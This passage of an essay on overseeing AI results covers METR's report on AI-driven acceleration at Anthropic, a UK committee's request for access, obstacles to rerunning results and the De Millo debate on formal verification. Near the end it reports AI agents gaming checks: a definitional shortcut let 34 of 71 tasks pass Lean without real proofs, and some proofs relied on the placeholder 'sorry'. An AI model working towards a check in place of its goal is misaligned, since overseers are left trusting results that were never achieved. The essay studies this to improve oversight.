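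Britain's parliament has tried to get access too. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the commercial reasons for withholding material from the public don't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

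Byrne's argument is strong. Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and a confidential reading wouldn't give competitors the material unless someone leaked it. A committee reading would still be much weaker than a public rerun, because everyone else would have to trust the committee as well as METR. But the committee could at least find out whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it saw.

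METR's estimate deserves considerable weight because METR had unusual access and disclosed the limits of what it could publish. White also writes that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions. But anyone outside METR and Anthropic has to rely on their testimony for the strongest part of the case.

### What better engineering can recover

Even with the full report, an outsider couldn't check every claim in the same way. Anyone with the scores and METR's code could recalculate the 1.9 figure, but the interviews couldn't be repeated exactly, because the staff remember the first round and the company has changed since. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration depends on how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI, which no document could show directly.

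An overseer should therefore ask why a result can't be rerun before deciding what to do about it.

| Obstacle | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Repeating the training of a large model | Cheaper computing, or rerunning only part of the work |
| Secrecy | Scores of Anthropic's unreleased models | Confidential access, a legal order, or a cryptographic proof |
| Missing records | An AI answer whose batch size nobody wrote down | Better records of future runs |
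| Lost starting conditions | Manhattan's traffic in 2025 without the toll | Only estimates from comparisons |

Engineering can help most with cost, and it can prevent much of the loss from missing records, as recorded batch sizes and Nix's saved environments show. But somebody has to set this up before the run. If nobody recorded the batch size, an auditor may still be able to try every plausible value, unless too many other details are also missing.

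Technology could solve part of the secrecy problem. FlashProve can prove the result of a computation while hiding its details, and a similar proof could in principle show that METR's figure of 1.9 follows from a hidden list of scores. An inspector would still have to check whether the scores were reported honestly and whether the tests measured anything important. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to use its legal power to obtain the full report, which requires no new technology.

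Engineering cannot restore the starting conditions of a past event. Simulations can help if people report the results as estimates, not reruns.

### The case against putting reruns first

De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers then restate the proof in their own terms, generalise it and use the theorem in other work, and their confidence grows if nothing goes wrong. De Millo and colleagues thought that long formal verifications of computer programs could never earn trust this way, because nobody can really read them. People would have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith" or not at all.

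The paper is still controversial. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a book of classic computer science papers, one of his colleagues complained about its "polemical overreach".

The Riemann proof is evidence against the paper's prediction. Nobody can yet explain all of it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence within a day. Their confidence was still partly social, since it relied on people who compiled the proof, wrote independent checkers and read the definition of the zeta function. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) had already argued in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that proof is unavoidably social and that formal verification doesn't conflict with this. A published rerun is one thing a community can use to decide what to believe.

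DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three original authors, apply their argument to OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They complain that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and gives no understanding. That is a serious loss for mathematicians who want to learn from a proof, but an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept a theorem may need little more than that bit and a careful reading of the theorem's statement.

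They also stress that human attention is limited, which raises the practical objection that few people rerun anything. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and noted that others ignored most of them. Sharing code doesn't protect anyone if nobody runs it, and Buzzard found that many of OpenAI's Lean projects were in this position. However, one competent person can rerun a result and publish the outcome for everyone, often without understanding the work, and software can do much of the labour. The 1% audit above would also deter a good deal of cheating, even though it would leave 99% of tasks unchecked. Overseers should therefore count completed reruns rather than results that could be rerun.

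Agreement between different methods can be better evidence that a theorem is true than an exact repeat. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. A mistake in one would not invalidate the others, whereas rerunning one proof check repeats any mistake in the checker. But when two methods disagree, people first need to know whether each side did its calculation correctly, and a rerun is usually the easiest way to find out. When the American and Japanese groups disagreed, checking their two proofs mechanically would have been more informative than a third proof, because it would have identified the faulty step.

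Different methods can also fail together. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz proof to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. De Moura's account doesn't support this, since the two bugs were unrelated, but both programs still accepted the same file.

The most serious objection is that favouring repeatable tasks can push supervision towards whatever is easy to check. De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979 against letting ease of verification dominate the design of programming languages. AI agents create a similar risk when they work towards a check instead of the goal behind it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which a shortcut in a definition let 34 of 71 tasks pass Lean without a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used the placeholder `sorry`. Listing the axioms would have exposed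 those proofs, but a shortcut in a definition can pass every rerun.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that no program can fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can only compare the statement with a formal version of the question, and someone must then check that this version matches the original. Checking that by program raises the same problem again, until a person decides what the words mean.

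METR's study has a milder form of the same bias. Its main estimate covers "well-specified tasks", partly because benchmarks can score them. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, may be faster or slower, and the benchmarks are much less informative about it.

Overseers should keep using easy, reliable checks, because automating them leaves more time for reading definitions, interviewing staff and following up odd results. But managers may keep the savings instead of putting them into that work, so an overseer should decide in advance how many hours to reserve for work that nobody can rerun, and publish what share of the total its reruns covered.
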